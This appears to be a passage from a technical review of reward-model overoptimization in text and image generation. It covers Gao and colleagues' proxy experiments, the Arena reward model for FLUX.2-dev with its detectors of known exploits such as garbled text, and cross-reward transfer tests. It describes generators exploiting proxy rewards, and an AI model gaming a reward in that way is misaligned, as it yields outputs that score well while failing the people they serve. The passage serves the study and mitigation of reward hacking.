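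Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in quality to responses outside the range of the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random errors in the proxy can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Responses that score 2 points above average on the proxy will then average 1 point above the mean gold score, and those that score 4 points above will average 2 points above. More optimization still improves quality, though by half as much as the proxy score suggests.

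One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy's top answer was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model is also flawed, since it scored a pothole above a sponge. The experiments measure only the gap between a proxy and the gold model, not any further gap between the gold model and people's judgments.

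### Later tests of the formulas

The reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a generator directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality and found that the formula had half the prediction error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for output length, a plausible cause, didn't remove the overoptimization.

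Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the coefficients change with the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gain for a simplified model of the problem:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of true quality among responses, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 0.01 and M = 100,000, the second term is log 2,001, or 7.6. Allowing a KL divergence above 7.6 then can't raise the limit, because the data contain too little information to guide the model further.

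To test the predicted dependence on data, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The peak gain closely followed the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added a little less than the one before. This fit far better than a gain proportional to M or to the square root of M. For the smallest proxies, however, log M fit about equally well. The gold standard was again a model, and because Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted existing responses, they haven't shown that the rule holds when training changes the generator.

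### ImageReward's tuning method

In 2023, Xu and colleagues also used ImageReward to tune the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, which made each picture by removing noise in 40 steps. They noticed that if the generator predicted the finished picture directly after about 30 steps, ImageReward's scores already separated good images from bad ones.

Their method, Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), stops at a random point in the last ten steps, makes this prediction and scores it. Because ImageReward is a neural network, a program can calculate how a small change in each of the generator's weights would change the score, then adjust the weights to raise the score. The researchers also kept some of the generator's ordinary training on existing pictures to keep it from quickly overfitting to the reward. People preferred the tuned generator's images to the original's in about 58% of comparisons.

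### A reward model trained on 5 million votes

A larger test of preference rewards comes from the company behind Arena, a website where people vote between two images without knowing which generators made them. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million of these votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. They added a single numerical output to Qwen3.6-27B, a general vision-language model, and trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss.

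They then trained FLUX.2-dev, an open image generator with 32 billion parameters, on 10,000 prompts from Arena users. At each step, the generator produced 24 images for each of 48 prompts, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. They measured progress by having Gemini 3.5 Flash compare images from the trained and untrained generators on 1,000 other prompts. Gemini judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as half a win.

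Training on the Arena reward model alone barely improved the generator. The reward kept rising, but the win rate against the untrained generator never exceeded 0.51. With PickScore as the only reward, the win rate never exceeded 0.46. The images increasingly left out things the prompt had asked for, because a single score lets gains in beauty make up for missing content.

Ban and colleagues therefore added other rewards one at a time:

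| Training | Gemini judge, Arena model | Gemini judge, PickScore | GPT-5.4 judge, Arena model | GPT-5.4 judge, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward alone | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| With a checklist of requested content | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| With questions about unrequested content too | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| With detectors of known exploits too | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
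| Average of the last two generators | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

Judge models produced these win rates, and each has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The checklist in the second row is the dependency-aware one from Arena-T2I Hard. Training a generator only on this checklist also worked poorly. It won 0.37 of comparisons, and its images lost detail. Simply mixing more preference scores doesn't help either. A published recipe that combined PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, with some training on object and text rewards, won only 0.29.

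Training on a checklist of requested content can encourage a generator to add objects the prompt didn't ask for. When one prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator trained with the checklist also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The questions about unrequested content discourage such additions. They apply only to the roughly 3,100 prompts that a language model classified as strict, such as a request for a spaceship with no background. With a looser prompt, such as one for an Impressionist country road, the user may welcome additions like flowers. When Ban and colleagues applied the questions to every prompt, the win rate with the Arena model fell from 0.64 to 0.60.

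### Detecting known exploits

Ban and colleagues examined 205 cases in which the generator had become worse and found two recurring failures. The generator added garbled text that nobody had requested, such as meaningless letters on a napkin. It also drifted toward photorealism, even when the prompt named a storybook illustrator's style.

A judge model can spot garbled text in a single image, but it is harder to tell whether an illustration is too realistic. The second detector therefore compares the new image with one that the untrained generator made from the same prompt. The judge sees both images, in both orders, and picks the more photorealistic one. If the prompt called for a non-photographic style and the judge picks the new image, the program records an exploit.

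Comparing the new image with the untrained generator's image only shows whether training has moved the style in an unwanted direction. The untrained generator's image isn't a ground truth, since it may be ugly or leave out half of the prompt, and the new image gets no credit for resembling it. The method therefore works for open-ended prompts that have no correct picture, but it can't catch a fault that the untrained generator already had to the same degree.

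The program first rescales each reward so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If either detector then finds an exploit in an image, a positive preference reward becomes 0 and a negative one stays the same, so 1.2 becomes 0 but −0.5 doesn't change. An image without an exploit gets no bonus, so the generator can't earn reward just by satisfying the detector. When Ban and colleagues instead added the detectors' verdicts to the reward, the win rate fell from 0.63 to 0.53 with the Arena model and from 0.57 to 0.42 with PickScore.

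However, the detectors didn't raise the overall win rate. They helped only when Ban and colleagues averaged the weight changes of the generator trained with detectors and the one trained without them. These two generators had different weaknesses. They clearly lost to the untrained generator on 234 and 204 prompts, with only 92 in common. Averaging the two gave 0.66 and 0.63, while averaging two versions from a single training run gave 0.64 and 0.56.

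### More votes and a human test

To test how much the 5 million votes mattered, Ban and colleagues repeated the training with earlier versions of the reward model, without the detectors. The win rate was 0.54 with 10,000 preference pairs, 0.61 with 100,000, 0.61 with 500,000 and 0.64 with all of them. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 pairs raised the win rate more than the next fiftyfold increase did. This slow growth is consistent with Aouad and colleagues' formula, but four imprecise win rates aren't enough to confirm it.

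The final generators trained with the new Arena reward model scored higher than those trained with PickScore when Gemini was the judge (0.66 vs. 0.63), but lower when GPT-5.4 was (0.57 vs. 0.62). PickScore was trained on about a tenth as much data as the Arena model. Gemini models also wrote the checklists, so the Gemini judge's scores may be biased toward the qualities these checklists reward.

On Arena's public leaderboard, people compared the trained generators with many others in blind votes. FLUX.2-dev's rating rose by 69 points to 1202, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the untrained version. Each rating has a margin of error of about 13 or 14 points, so the gain is well beyond chance. Ideogram 4's rating rose by about 20 points to 1224, the highest of any open model at the time. Ban and colleagues had also rewarded Ideogram 4 for writing text correctly,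 because training had damaged this ability.

The leaderboard shows that Arena's voters prefer the results, but the reward model was trained on votes from the same website, so people with other tastes or purposes might see a smaller gain. Ban and colleagues also ran each experiment only once and chose the best of five saved versions using the same 1,000 prompts on which they report the win rates.

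### Do gains carry over to other reward models?

A generator that has learned something people like should also score higher on reward models that were not used to train it. If only the training reward rises, the generator has probably exploited it.

Kim and Mills (2026), in *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation*, ran a mild version of this test without training the generator. An image generator starts from random noise, and some noise leads to better pictures. They trained small networks to predict the HPSv2 score from the prompt and the noise, picked the most promising of 100 noise samples, and compared the resulting image with one from ordinary noise. On 100 prompts, their best network gave these results:

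| Score | Prompts with a higher score |
|---|---|
| HPSv2 (the target) | 58 |
| HPSv3 | 61 |
| PickScore | 56 |
| ImageReward | 43 |
| All four | 16 |

Kim and Mills conclude that gains on HPSv2 tend to carry over to HPSv3 and PickScore but not to ImageReward. The evidence is weak, because chance alone would give 50 and the margin of error is about 10. The results also cover only one generator, SDXL. With three others, the same kind of network slightly raised the average ImageReward score.

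Stronger evidence comes from inpainting, in which a generator fills in a masked part of an image. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses reward models instead of human labellers.

 For each masked picture and prompt, a generator made 16 candidates, and one of nine reward models picked the best and the worst. The generator then trained on these pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred image more likely and the rejected one less likely, with no separate reward during training. GPT-4 rated the results from 0 to 100 on a benchmark called BrushBench:

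| Source of the labels | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 79.4 | 83.9 |
| Random labels | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 84.2 |
| Average ranking by all nine | 82.2 | 84.6 |

PickScore was the better labeler for BrushNet, and HPSv2 was better for FLUX.1 Fill. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the reward models' opposite biases. Training on HPSv2's labels made pictures brighter, busier and more vivid, while training on PickScore's made them dimmer, simpler and more muted. BrushNet's pictures were already vivid, so HPSv2's labels made them too vivid, but FLUX.1 Fill's were plain and improved with the same labels.

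The generator also affected whether gains on one reward model carried over to another. Training BrushNet on PickScore's labels lowered its HPSv2 score from 27.51 to 27.32, although GPT-4's rating went up. Training FLUX.1 Fill on either PickScore or HPSv2 raised its score on the other. A drop on a second reward model doesn't prove that the generator has exploited the first, since the second may have the stronger bias.

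The biases may come from the human choices used to train the scoring models. In a sample of HPSv2's training data, GPT-4 rated the colors of winning images 4.1 points higher than those of losing images, but it found almost no difference in PickScore's. This could explain why HPSv2 favors vivid pictures, but not why PickScore favors muted ones, because nearly equal color ratings for winners and losers should make a score neutral about color.

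As the amount of training data labeled by HPSv2 grew, scores from several reward models kept improving while GPT-4's ratings fell. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern for text. Averaging the rankings of all nine models reduced this problem because HPSv2's and PickScore's biases partly cancel out. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the models share, such as the bias toward attractive images in the Arena-T2I Hard study. Yuan and colleagues still found some exploitation in their averaged version and later recalibrated it. They report that 30 volunteers preferred their final generators to earlier ones in blind comparisons.

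### Does higher accuracy make a better training reward?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its pairwise accuracy on a fixed test set, and some evidence supports this. In Ban and colleagues' experiments, more preference data improved the trained generators. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxy reward models with equal error on held-out pairs resist overoptimization equally well. Hu and colleagues found that judges with higher accuracy on MMRB2 also made better picks from eight outputs.

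A reward model's accuracy is a much poorer guide when training changes the generator. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight strong reward models that were well matched to the language model they were used to train. Their accuracy on the benchmark ranged from 55.5% to 68.5%, but the trained models' average results all fell between 59.5 and 60.7. The least accurate of the eight produced the best result. In *R-Align* (2026), two judge models with similar benchmark accuracy were each used to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one trained model kept improving on other tests while the other's performance collapsed.

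In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found cases where the more accurate judge was the worse reward. They trained some judges of short stories to reason before giving a verdict and others to give the verdict immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the story-writing model trained with the immediate judge reached a higher peak rating from a 32-billion-parameter gold model. Five of the eight differences were clearly larger than chance. Among versions of a single reasoning judge, one with 79.2% accuracy also trained a better story-writing model than a later version with 82.3%.

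These results depend heavily on the gold model, which gives immediate verdicts and belongs to the same model family as the judges, so it may rate stories the way the immediate judges do. In one setting, the writer that the gold model rated higher opened 94% of its stories with the same line, which few readers would call good writing. A different model compared stories from two of the settings and preferred the immediate judge's writer in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to be conclusive. The two kinds of judge also differed in their training method, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference in results.

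Accuracy can mislead even with a perfect gold standard, because it counts all errors equally, whether or not training can exploit them. Suppose reward A ranks a random 20% of pairs wrongly, and reward B makes mistakes only on images with garbled text, which it always prefers. If such images occur in 5% of the test pairs, B has 95% accuracy and A has 80%. A's random errors make training noisy but don't push the image generator toward any particular flaw, whereas training on B fills the images with garbled text, and B's accuracy on these new images falls sharply.

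This also helps explain why accuracy predicted the picks from eight outputs so well. Choosing the best of eight corresponds to a KL divergence of only 1.2, so the outputs stay close to those in the test, whereas long training moves them much farther away. A benchmark may predict training results better if its makers check it against such results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a higher correlation than other benchmarks with the outcomes of both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.
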